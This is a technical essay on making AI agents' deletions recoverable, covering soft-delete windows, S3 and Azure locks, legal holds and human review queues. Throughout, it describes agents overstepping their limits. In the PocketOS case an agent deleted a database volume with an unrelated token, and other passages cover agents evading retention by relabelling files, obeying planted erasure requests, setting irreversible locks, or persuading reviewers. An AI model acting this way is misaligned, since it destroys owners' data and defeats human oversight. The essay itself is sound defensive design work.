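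Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists standard storage in a single region at $0.000027397 per gibibyte per hour, or about $0.02 per gigabyte per month. Google charges the same rate for soft-deleted data as for live data. A company that deletes 200 GB a day and keeps it for 30 days holds 6,000 GB of deleted data, which costs about $120 a month. If it deletes 5 TB a day, it holds 150,000 GB and pays about $3,000 a month.

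The table below gives the cheapest window at this price, assuming one wrongful deletion a month.

| Data deleted per day | Loss if a wrongful deletion becomes permanent | Cheapest window |
|---|---|---|
| 200 GB | $10,000 | 64 days |
| 200 GB | $1,000 | 6.6 days |
| 5 TB | $10,000 | 4.9 days |
| 5 TB | $1,000 | 2.2 days |
| 5 TB | $100 | None |

The best window depends heavily on L, which is hard to estimate, but a window that is too long usually costs less than one that is too short. In the first row, storage and expected losses together come to about $12 a day with the 64-day window, $13.50 with a 90-day window and $72 with a 48-hour window. In the model, a 1% chance of losing $1 million counts the same as a certain loss of $10,000. A small company that could not survive the larger loss should choose a longer window than the model gives.

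Storage prices are rising at some providers. Cloudflare's *Updates to R2 pricing in 2027* (2026) announces a 23% increase, from $0.015 to $0.0185 per gigabyte per month, which existing pay-as-you-go customers will pay from 15 March 2027. Klaba (2026) writes in *Public Cloud* that the hosting company OVHcloud pays six times as much for memory as it did a year earlier and that storage is following the same trajectory. A 23% rise would shorten the 64-day window by only about six days, so it matters much less than a tenfold error in L.

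For colder storage, which is cheaper but meant for rarely read data, a long soft-delete window may add little to the cost of deleting recent archives. Google Cloud charges for at least 90 days of its Coldline tier even if the customer deletes the data sooner, but it reduces that early-deletion charge when soft delete keeps the data for part of that time.

### A separate window for scratch data

Much of what an agent deletes is scratch data, such as build output, query results and temporary copies. Noer and Roth note that with a 7-day window, a file that exists for one hour is billed for that hour plus seven days. That is 169 times the cost of storing it without soft delete. Google recommends putting temporary files in separate buckets with soft delete turned off, and Terra, a research platform, gives its users similar advice about intermediate data.

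A short window is safer than none and costs much less than a long one. If 5 TB is deleted each day, keeping it for two days costs about $200 a month, compared with $3,000 for 30 days. Google's built-in feature doesn't allow a two-day window. The window must be either zero or at least 7 days, and 7 days would cost about $700 a month. A designer could instead have the agent's delete tool move scratch files to a holding bucket that the agent can't otherwise change, with a rule that deletes each file after two days.

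Any exemption also gives an agent a way around the longer window. An agent told to reduce the storage bill might label customer files as temporary or move them into the scratch area, and then delete them. It could do this without intending to evade the window, because old invoices can look like clutter. A person should decide which locations are exempt, and the agent should not be able to create new ones or change their labels.

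Exempting a whole bucket is also safer than exempting a folder inside a protected bucket. To move a file from a protected bucket to an exempt scratch bucket, the agent has to copy it and delete the original, which stays recoverable for the full window. If the exemption covers a folder in the same bucket, the agent may be able to move the file there by renaming it, which leaves no deleted original to recover.

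Some organisations use cost to decide which buckets to exempt from soft delete. Noer and Roth describe a script that lists every bucket where soft delete adds more than a chosen percentage to the bill, and can turn the feature off for those buckets. An agent that has been deleting valuable data in bulk could raise a bucket's charges enough to put it on the list, so someone should check what a bucket contains before exempting it.

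An operator may also turn off soft delete because it seems to duplicate a backup. Instaclustr, which runs databases for other companies, disabled it on Google Cloud because its backups already last 7 days and soft delete would have kept the expired files for another 7 at the customer's expense. The backups protect against deletions inside the database, but soft delete would protect the backups themselves if an agent obtained credentials for the bucket that holds them.

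### Keeping versions by age

Many undo features, including those of OpenDev and Hermes, keep a fixed number of versions. This limits storage, but an agent stuck in a loop can fill the history with bad versions. If it saves a damaged file every three seconds, a 20-version history loses the last good copy within a minute.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that if a system keeps only a fixed number of backups, an attacker can deliberately create enough bad ones to replace the good ones. NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* therefore recommends keeping backups for a fixed period instead. With a 30-day rule, a good copy lasts 30 days however many bad ones follow it.

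The retention period should start when a newer version replaces the old one. Suppose someone wrote a contract two years ago and an agent overwrites it today. If the system counts from the date the contract was written, the old version is already past the 30-day limit and the next purge will remove it.

Keeping every version for a fixed time can use a lot of storage when a file is saved often. A 1 MB file saved every three seconds produces 28,800 versions a day, or 864 GB over 30 days. Storing that costs about $17 a month, but a runaway agent with larger files could fill the available space. If that happens, the system should refuse new writes and alert someone. If it deletes the oldest versions to make room, the agent can again cause the good copy to be deleted.

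Keeping fewer of the older copies also limits the cost. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, so about a dozen backups cover nearly three months. The older backups are further apart, so restoring from two months ago can lose up to a month of changes, and a file that someone created and deleted between two monthly backups may appear in neither.

### Weekends, holidays and slow restores

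The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday. That would have been enough for Crane, who noticed within minutes. But a system that nobody checks between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday goes unchecked for 64 hours, or 88 if Monday is a holiday, so a 48-hour window can open and close before anyone looks.

NCSC advises setting the delay according to how often the owner monitors the system, and adds that a delay works only if an alert reaches the owner. When a customer deleted the wrong database volume in May 2026, Railway replied automatically that the volume could be restored within 48 hours through a link sent to the account's email address (shawn-gay, 2026, *Postgres DB Recovery*). If that address belongs to someone on leave, the link may expire before they read the email.

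A purge rule can require, for example, that at least seven days and at least three full working days have passed since the deletion. The second condition matters most around long public holidays. If only one person uses the data, the retention period needs to be longer than that person's longest holiday, or a second person needs to receive the alerts.

The window also has to leave time for the restore. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* estimates that its service restores about 10 million objects an hour, so a billion objects take around four days. With a 7-day window, the owner of a bucket that large has to notice the deletion and start restoring within about three days. In the worked example, about 14% of mistakes would still be undiscovered by then. For large collections, the model should use S(T − R), where R is the time a restore takes.

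### Requests for erasure

Privacy law can require an organisation to destroy data it would otherwise keep for recovery. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation has one month to respond to an erasure request. According to Secure Privacy's *GDPR Article 17 Right to Erasure*, it can take up to two more months for complex or numerous requests if it explains the delay within the first month. A 90-day recovery window for personal data is hard to reconcile with these deadlines, and even a 30-day window can be too long. If staff spend five days checking a request before soft-deleting the records, the purge comes on day 35.

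Regulators differ on whether erased data may stay in backups. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) accepts that it may remain there until an established schedule overwrites it. ICO's *Right to erasure* requires the organisation to put the data "beyond use" in the meantime and to tell people what will happen to it. The Polish regulator took a stricter position in November 2025. ODO 24's *Data deletion from backups* quotes it as saying that organisations must also delete the data from backup copies.

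The ICO's guidance concerns backups. It is harder to argue that a soft-deleted row in a live database is beyond use, and the row is not beyond use if support staff can still look it up to answer a complaint.

Many organisations struggle to erase data. The European Data Protection Board's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) reports on how organisations carry out erasure, drawing on a review by thirty-two data protection authorities. Zero Day Diary's *EDPB says right to erasure is still being undermined* (2026) lists backups among the recurring difficulties.

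The delays also add up when one system copies data from another. In *Data retention in a distributed system*, Kissner advises tracing every path from the original data to its copies and adding up the delays along each one. Suppose a customer database keeps soft-deleted rows for 14 days, an analytics system replaces its copy every 7 days, and backups of the analytics system last 30 days. The data can then survive for 51 days. Kissner also recommends deleting data somewhat earlier than required, because machines fail and deletion jobs sometimes don't run.

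Erasure requests therefore need a separate route that can purge data before the ordinary window ends, unless a legal hold blocks it. The agent shouldn't control this route, because it could then make any deletion final by describing it as an erasure request. An attacker could do the same by planting a fake request in an email that the agent reads. The route should accept only requests that a person has verified and purge only the records those requests cover.

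Restoring an old snapshot can bring back personal data that the organisation has erased. Kissner suggests storing the randomly generated identifiers of users whose data was erased, so that a program can repeatedly check whether any of it remains. The same program should run after every restore, before the restored data goes back into use.

### Leaked secrets

Sometimes an agent saves a password or access key in a shared file. Soft-deleting the file leaves the secret in the old versions for the whole retention window, and someone may already have copied it. The right first step is to cancel the secret at the service that accepts it. The recoverable copies are then harmless and can stay until the ordinary purge.

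Deleting a secret, such as a password, from Azure Key Vault doesn't cancel it either, because the database or website it unlocks will still accept it. Nobody can read a deleted secret in the vault, but a user with the right permission can recover it. If the customer has turned on purge protection, nobody can permanently delete the secret before the retention period ends.

Nobody can cancel a passport scan or a medical record, so the owner should immediately remove everyone's access, including access to old versions, and then use the same early purge as for erasure requests. An agent could safely be allowed to restrict access in such an emergency, provided that a person can reverse the restriction and only a person can order the purge.

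## Locks and legal holds that the agent cannot lift

Cloud providers offer locks that stop ordinary users, and in some cases even the owner of the account, from shortening a retention window.

### Object Lock on Amazon S3

Users can add data to write-once storage but cannot change or delete it while a lock lasts. Amazon's version, S3 Object Lock, requires versioning and applies to individual versions of an object. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes three kinds of protection:

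- Governance mode lasts for a fixed period. A user who wants to shorten the period or delete the version early needs a special bypass permission, and the request must include a header (an extra line of information) that asks for the bypass.
- Compliance mode also lasts for a fixed period, but nobody can shorten it, including the root user, who otherwise has full control of the AWS account. The only way to delete the data early is to delete the whole account.
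- A legal hold has no end date. Any user with permission to place legal holds can also remove them.

A version can have both a retention period and a legal hold, and nobody can delete it until both have ended.

Amazon's web console sends the bypass header by default, so the header does not guard against accidental deletion there. An administrator with the bypass permission can delete a governance-mode object in the console like any other object, and so could an agent working in the administrator's browser.

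An agent can still hide or replace a locked object. An ordinary delete request adds a delete marker, and an overwrite creates a new version. Both succeed, but the locked version remains, which is very close to delayed finality. Only a request to permanently delete the locked version itself fails.

The main difference is when the retention period starts. Amazon S3 counts a bucket's default period from each version's creation date, so an old file may have no protection left when an agent deletes it. A designer can have the delete tool first copy the file to a separate locked bucket, where the copy counts as new and gets the full period.

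A user who uploads an object can set a retention period for it that overrides the bucket's default. An agent with permission to set retention could therefore save a backup with a one-day lock in a bucket whose default is 30 days. The bucket's policy can impose a minimum, but withholding the permission is simpler because the default applies automatically.

### Azure's unlocked and locked policies

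On Microsoft Azure, a time-based immutability policy starts out unlocked. According to Microsoft, an unlocked policy blocks deletion and overwriting, but an administrator, or an attacker with the administrator's credentials, can shorten or remove it. Once someone locks the policy, nobody can shorten or remove it. Microsoft recommends the unlocked state only for short tests, typically of less than 24 hours.

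| Protection | Who can lift it early | Who can lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| S3 governance mode | A user with the bypass permission | Any user with permission to set retention |
| S3 compliance mode | Nobody, short of deleting the AWS account | Any user with permission to set retention |
| S3 legal hold | Any user with permission to place holds | Not applicable; it has no end date |
| Azure unlocked policy | Any user with permission to change the policy | The same users |
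| Azure locked policy | Nobody | The same users, but only five times if the policy covers a whole container |
| Azure legal hold | Any user with permission to clear it | Not applicable; it has no end date |

Azure groups files into containers, and containers into storage accounts. Microsoft's *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data* explains that nobody can delete a storage account while one of its containers has a locked policy, but that an unlocked policy does not prevent deletion of the account.

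Azure's locks also work differently from Amazon's when an agent deletes a file. If the file is already under a policy, the delete request fails and the file stays visible. If the agent soft-deletes the file before someone adds a policy, Azure still purges it when the soft-delete period ends. A reviewer who wants to keep the file has to restore it before adding the policy.

### The NCSC's four measures

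The NCSC's principles for protecting cloud backups from ransomware attackers also suit agents well, because they allow for the possibility that a destructive request may come from a valid account. The first principle is that backups should be resilient to destructive actions, and the NCSC suggests four measures for achieving this.

| Measure | What happens to a deletion request | What the measure assumes about monitoring |
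|---|---|---|
| Block changes | The service rejects it until a period set in advance has ended | Nobody has to watch for requests, but someone must discover other damage before the backup expires |
| Soft-delete by default | The service hides the backup and keeps it where customer accounts can't alter it | The owner checks the health of the backups often enough to notice within the recovery period |
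| Delay requests | The service waits for an agreed time before carrying it out | An alert reaches the owner even if the owner's own systems are compromised |
| Forbid destructive requests from customer accounts | The service rejects it unless someone authorises it through a separate channel | Nobody has to notice the request in time, but whoever authorises exceptions must recognise a false one |

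NCSC spells out the monitoring needed for soft delete and delays. The other two entries follow from how the measures work.

Blocking changes works even when nobody is watching, but it stops the owner from removing something that shouldn't be there. The fourth measure leaves the owner a way to remove it, so it best suits an agent's purge requests. The NCSC applies this measure to machine identities as well as people, so it would cover an agent's account.

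The separate channel must be one that the agent can't use. An agent that manages the owner's inbox can click a confirmation link sent by email. A phone call to a known number or an approval on a device that the agent can't operate is safer.

NCSC also wants alerts for mass deletion requests, backups that stop, and changes to retention periods, encryption or administrator accounts, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Failed attempts matter with agents because the owner learns that an agent tried to do something it shouldn't, such as shortening a lock, even though no data was lost.

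### A second person and a separate account

Azure Backup can require a second person's authorization before anyone turns off soft delete, deletes backups or shortens their retention. For these actions, an administrator also needs permission on a separate resource called a Resource Guard. Microsoft presents this as protection against a rogue administrator, and it should work equally well against an agent running with an administrator's credentials.

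The scheme involves a second person only if someone else controls the Resource Guard. It also fails if the agent can use both people's accounts. A second AI agent is a poor substitute for the second person, because instructions planted in a document could mislead both agents. Restoring data should need only one person's approval, since waiting for a second would prolong the outage.

A separate backup account limits what a stray credential can reach. Azure Backup keeps its copies in a storage account that Microsoft maintains outside the customer's subscription. Customers can do something similar by opening a second cloud account and letting the first one add backups to it but not delete them. The token that the agent used at PocketOS would not have worked in a second account. A separate account also stops the agent from getting around compliance mode by deleting the account that holds the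 backups, provided that the agent has no credentials that could do so.

An attacker can also block recovery without touching the backups, by disabling every account that could restore them. NCSC therefore advises against letting any single account control all access, and recommends agreeing on another way to regain access. For instance, the owner might keep a passphrase on paper and give it to the backup provider over the phone.

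### Legal holds in litigation

Legal holds come from the duty to preserve evidence. In the United States, an organisation that reasonably anticipates a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to keep relevant documents. The Sedona Conference, a nonprofit law and policy institute, describes a legal hold in its *Commentary on Legal Holds, Second Edition* (2019) as a process that begins with a notice suspending normal disposal, including automated deletion. A government investigation or a tax audit can also call for a legal hold.

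In the well-known case *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, Laura Zubulake, an equities trader, sued the bank UBS for sex discrimination. Judge Scheindlin (2003) held that UBS's duty to preserve evidence began in April 2001, four months before Zubulake filed a formal complaint, because the relevant people at UBS already expected her to sue. Once the duty begins, a company must suspend its routine destruction of documents. It doesn't have to keep everything, because Scheindlin thought that would cripple large companies. The duty covers the people likely to have relevant information. It usually doesn't extend to backup tapes kept only for disaster recovery, unless they hold the sole copy of a key person's documents.

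In August 2001, UBS told its employees to keep relevant documents, but its lawyers didn't tell the technical staff to stop reusing backup tapes until August 2002. Six tapes and part of a seventh went missing. Judge Scheindlin made UBS pay to question some witnesses again, but refused to tell the jury that it could assume the lost emails would have hurt the bank's case. In a later ruling in the case, *Opinion and Order*, the court found that some employees had deleted relevant emails despite the instructions. A company that tells its staff to keep emails but lets an agent go on deleting them repeats the mistake UBS made with its tapes.

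Under a federal rule amended in 2015, courts can sanction a party for losing electronic evidence only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it and nothing can replace it, as the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains. The most severe sanctions also require that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

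The organisation's lawyers normally issue the hold. New York Legal Ethics' *Duty to Preserve E-Data When Litigation Threatens* says they should also speak to key employees directly and repeat the instructions periodically. The Sedona Conference recommends that every hold process include a way to release the hold once the duty to preserve data ends, so normal deletion can resume. North Dakota State University's *Litigation Hold Procedures* requires a cross-check before release.

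### Holding an agent's deletions

The same mechanism works when no lawsuit is in sight. If an alert, a complaint or a reviewer's doubt concerns something an agent deleted, the system places a hold on it, and the purge job skips it until a named person releases the hold. In a database, the purge job needs one extra condition:

```sql
DELETE FROM deleted_items d
WHERE d.purge_after < now()
  AND NOT EXISTS (
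    SELECT 1 FROM holds h
    WHERE h.item_id = d.id
      AND h.released_at IS NULL
  );
```

The condition counts every open hold, so if a customer and a lawyer have each placed one, the lawyer's hold still protects the item after the customer's is released. A hold placed while the job is running may come too late, so the hold tool should check that the item still exists before it reports success.

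Releasing a hold is risky if the purge date has already passed. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's folder on 1 December and the window is 30 days. The customer complains on 29 December, which triggers a hold. On 20 January a reviewer looks at the wrong folder, sees nothing wrong and releases the hold. The query above would destroy the customer's folder that night. S3 has the same problem, because the retention period keeps running during a legal hold.

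A short grace period after the release avoids this. If D is the deletion date, T the retention window, R the date on which the last hold was released and g the grace period, the earliest purge date P is

P = max(D + T, R + g)

With a grace period of seven days, the folder survives until 27 January, and the customer can object again when told of the release.

A hold has no end date, but it should have a review date, when a named person must either release it or set a new date. If nobody responds, the hold stays in place and the reminder goes to someone more senior. Extending a hold then means moving its review date or adding more items to it. A reasonable division of powers would be:

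| Who | Place | Extend | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring program | Yes, on the items behind the alert | No | No |
| Agent | Yes, on items it deleted itself, up to a storage limit | No | No |
| User who complains | Yes, on their own data | No | No |
| Named reviewer | Yes | Yes, except lawyers' holds | Yes, except lawyers' holds |
| Organisation's lawyers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether an agent should be able to place a hold is debatable. An agent that realises it has deleted the wrong table can immediately stop the deletion from becoming permanent, even when no reviewer is awake, and an unnecessary hold usually just takes up some storage. But a confused or manipulated agent could place thousands of holds, filling the disk and sending the reviewer more requests than they can handle. The storage limit caps the space that holds can use, and restricting the agent to holds on its own deletions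 prevents it from blocking everyone else's.

An agent must never be able to release a hold, not even one it placed. Otherwise, an agent that wrongly believes a deletion is correct could release the hold and go ahead. On S3, the same permission lets its holder both place and remove legal holds, so the agent must not have it. The agent should instead call a small service that only places them.

The system should log who placed and released each hold, and why. Azure requires a tag, such as a case number, on each container-level hold and records the user and the time. It doesn't audit changes to version-level holds, so a designer who uses them needs a separate log.

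A lawyer's hold should also be able to override more than a reviewer's hold. A lawyer may have grounds to keep personal data that someone has asked the organisation to erase. A reviewer's doubt about an agent's clean-up job is a much weaker reason to keep that data, so a verified erasure request should normally override the reviewer's hold.

### What a hold costs

The storage cost depends mostly on how much data the hold covers. A company that deletes 5 TB a day and suspends all purging for six months accumulates about 900 TB. At $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing that costs $18,000 a month, and each further month of the hold raises the monthly bill by $3,000. A hold on one disputed 200 GB database costs $4 a month. Microsoft charges the same rate for immutable data as for ordinary data, though the extra versions add to the bill.

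Locks can also interfere with ordinary work. Some database backup tools create a file and then add to it, which an Azure policy blocks by default, so a lock meant to protect backups can prevent these tools from making them.

### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

In the copyright case between *The New York Times* and OpenAI, a very broad legal hold conflicted with OpenAI's promise to remove deleted ChatGPT chats from its systems within 30 days. The *Times* and other news organisations argued that evidence was disappearing, because people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might be especially likely to delete their chats.

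In January 2025, the magistrate judge in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside the chats that users had deleted. On 13 May, the judge ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025).

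The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most use of OpenAI's API, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers whose contracts already kept OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI said it kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

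OpenAI (2025) objected in court that the plaintiffs could already sample from the tens of billions of conversations it had retained. It argued that, on the plaintiffs' own position, at least 99.994% of the additional data was irrelevant to their claims, and that complying with the order as written would require months of engineering work. It also argued that the reasoning behind the order didn't apply to API customers, because they couldn't selectively delete their logs to hide wrongdoing.

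Wang told the parties at a hearing on 27 May that the order was "not forever", as Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported. But it had no end date. On 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

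OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved this on 9 October in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which both sides had negotiated. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to nearly 90 listed web domains, wherever the users were.

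OpenAI says the remaining data dates from April to September, although the order came in May. The data probably starts in April because chats deleted late that month were still within their 30-day window when the order arrived.

The stipulation gives no date for destroying the preserved chats. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting chat logs and hiding its ability to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (AsiaOne, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). As of November 2026, the court had not yet ruled on summary judgment (a decision without a trial), according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

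OpenAI may therefore still have a copy of a chat that a user deleted in June 2025, relying on the 30-day promise. An operator that offers delayed finality should say from the start that a legal hold can postpone the purge. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, advise building controls that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. They also suggest recording the volume, cost and privacy burden of a hold, because those figures help a company negotiate an end to it.

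### When the lock is the mistake

Nobody can change a compliance lock, unlike Wang's order, which could end because a court could change it. An agent that sets a compliance lock has therefore taken an irreversible action, even though it has deleted nothing. That action would fall in R4 under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme if the lock causes a harm that nobody can undo.

An agent can make an expensive mistake by choosing the wrong unit for a retention period. S3 accepts periods in days or years, with a minimum of one day and no maximum (AWS), while Azure's maximum is 146,000 days, or 400 years. Suppose an agent means to lock 100 TB of backups in S3 for 30 days but chooses years. At $0.02 per gigabyte per month, the intended lock costs about $2,000 and the 30-year lock about $720,000. The owner can stop the charges only by deleting the AWS account and everything else in it.

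Extending a lock also can't be undone. Anyone who can set retention on S3 can also lengthen an existing compliance lock. Azure allows only five extensions to a container's policy, so an agent that makes five needless one-day extensions leaves the owner unable to extend it when an investigation requires it.

A lock on the wrong data can also do harm. If an agent saves customers' medical records in a compliance-mode bucket with a default retention period of seven years, the organisation can't delete them when a customer asks. In Azure, a lock on a virtual machine's disk can stop the machine from working, because Azure blocks every write to the disk or, if versioning is on, saves each write as a new version.

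If each customer's records are encrypted with a separate key, the organisation can partly get around a lock on deletion by destroying that key, which leaves the records in place but unreadable. But anyone else who can destroy the key can do the same, so the key needs the same protection from the agent as the data.

The agent should therefore have no permission to set or lengthen locks. A person can set the bucket's default lock period, test it in governance mode, and add a policy that caps how long any lock may last. The default should be short, because an agent that can write to the bucket can still fill it with junk that nobody can clear until the locks expire. If an item needs longer protection, a legal hold is safer than a longer lock, because a person can release the hold.

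## Getting a person to review before the data is purged

If nobody reviews an agent's deletions before the retention window closes, the delay only postpones the loss. A legal hold has the same weakness, because nobody can place one until someone notices the deletion. The designer has to decide what happens to data that nobody has reviewed by the purge date, and how to show a person the riskier deletions well before then.

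### What happens when the window ends

The system can follow one of three rules.

| Rule | Data it suits | What goes wrong if reviewers fall behind |
|---|---|---|
| Purge by default | Build output, caches and other data a program can recreate; personal data with an erasure deadline | Mistakes become final without anyone having seen them |
| Keep until a person approves | Production databases, encryption keys, contracts, anything with no other copy | Storage grows, and reviewers may approve the backlog in bulk |
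| Purge low-risk items and hold the rest | A mixture of both kinds | Held items pile up, and valuable items wrongly classed as low-risk disappear |

Purging low-risk items and holding the rest is probably best for an organisation with many agents, but the risk class then determines which deletions nobody will review. A person should set the class using the location or type of the data rather than the agent's description of what it deleted. The system should hold anything without a class.

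Purview, Microsoft's records-management service, can keep data until a person approves its permanent deletion. When an item's retention period ends, Microsoft emails the designated reviewers, and one of them must confirm the deletion. A reviewer can approve disposal, relabel the item, extend its retention or add other reviewers, and must write a comment to approve (SharePoint Maven's *How to set up a disposition review for content under retention*). Approval is the only one of these choices that nobody can reverse, so it is a good place for a small obstacle like the comment.

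Customers can also turn on automatic approval, which deletes an item if nobody acts at the final review stage within a set time (14 days unless changed). This amounts to purging by default after a longer window. According to Microsoft, the setting also applies to items already in the queue. Agents should have no access to this setting, because turning it on can approve the whole backlog at once.

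A review queue can also become outdated. *Priority cleanup* is a Microsoft feature for removing mailbox items. After an administrator disables a cleanup policy, reviewers still see the old list of items and get emails about them (*Priority cleanup enables removal of items on hold from Microsoft 365 mailboxes*). In the one test described, approving an item on that list had no effect. A queue for agents' deletions should check the current state of each item when the reviewer opens it.

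Letting the owners of the data choose the rules may not improve protection. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a similar arrangement with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on an AI reviewer, and a third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including deletion. The third group blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the first group and 14.5 points less than the second. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually approved the action when asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

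Owners choosing a rule for the end of the window might well do the same, asking to approve every purge and then approving nearly all of them. It seems better for the designer to set the defaults and let owners make exceptions.

### How people answer prompts

Approval fatigue sets in when people answer so many prompts that they stop reading them. User review was a factor in 105 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, including the 80 that involved automatic approval. In one report, the prompt showed only a command to run a Python setup script, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

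Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure had risen to 97% by August 2026, and that 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless.

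Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic published the result to support making its AI reviewer the default. But the decline over a session is what one would expect from fatigue.

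Experienced users also delegate more. New users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session (Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*). Anthropic attributes the rise to growing trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work.

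Even people who review an agent's code carefully often approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%, against 43% of the others), so warning people about the risk is unlikely to be enough to make them review closely.

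The usual remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that letting Claude Code run commands without approval inside a sandbox cut its prompts by 84%. But *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) concludes from a simulation with assumed fatigue rates that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

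### What review after the action adds

A person who reviews a deletion afterwards can see what it did and judge a whole task at once, and the agent doesn't have to wait for them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI in which manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

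Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to larger pieces of work. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of Claude's proposed plans, although many of the plan rejections may be about how to do the work rather than about danger. In the developer survey, people who inspected diffs, which show how files have changed, were less likely to wave through destructive commands and three other types of action, but the survey can't show whether the diffs made them more careful.

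The best test of showing reviewers a command's effects used an AI reviewer. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox, gives the reviewer a short report of what changed, and then keeps the result or rolls it back. They wrote 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, and paired each with a safe version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

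| What the AI reviewer saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the reviewer could be safe only by being suspicious of everything. In one task, a database migration also dropped three tables. This wasn't apparent from the command, but the report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB. Such a report would presumably help people too, though nobody has tested this.

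Caper reviews each change before keeping it, whereas a retention window lets the change take effect first. One drawback is that reviewers can miss a single bad deletion in a batch of hundreds. If an agent removes 399 cache files and the only copy of a signed contract, a reviewer who sees "400 temporary files" will probably approve. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes hard to review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents write.

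The other drawback is that later work comes to depend on the deletion. Suppose an agent drops a "discount" column from a price table and then rewrites thirty invoices to work without it. Restoring the column three weeks later leaves it blank for every price added since, and the invoices still ignore it. Restoring the whole table from a snapshot could instead erase the newer prices. Waghmare and Sufi found a similar problem when restored files wiped out later edits.

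Review should happen long before the purge. A team with a 30-day window might aim to review deletions of production data within one working day and everything else within a week, and use the remaining time to correct mistakes the reviewer missed. Asking a person for approval before the action still makes sense when the action is rare and even a short outage would be expensive.

### The review record

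A reviewer needs enough information to decide without opening five other systems. A record for a deleted table might look like this:

| Field | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | Table "bookings", production, 41,200 rows, with a preview of ten | Storage service |
| Owner and dependents | Reservations team; the checkout service read it six minutes before the deletion | Ownership list and access logs |
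| Task and permitted scope | "Remove unused test tables"; staging only | The user's request and standing rules |
| Stated reason | "Unused test table" | The agent |
| Credential | A token created for managing web domains | Access log |
| Time left | Purge on 14 December at 09:00 UTC, in five working days | Retention system |
| Restore button | Restores the table; warns of three later changes that conflict | Retention system |

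The agent supplies only the stated reason. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that an approval request show the harness's own warning before the agent's words, because an agent can calmly explain a dangerous command. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its AI reviewer entirely so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. A person should probably still see the reason, placed below the facts, because a mismatch between the two is a useful warning. Here the agent called the table unused, but a live service had just read it.

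A mismatch between a credential's purpose and its use can be another warning. At PocketOS, an agent used a token created for managing domains to delete a database volume, which would have looked odd to anyone who saw the token's purpose next to the deletion.

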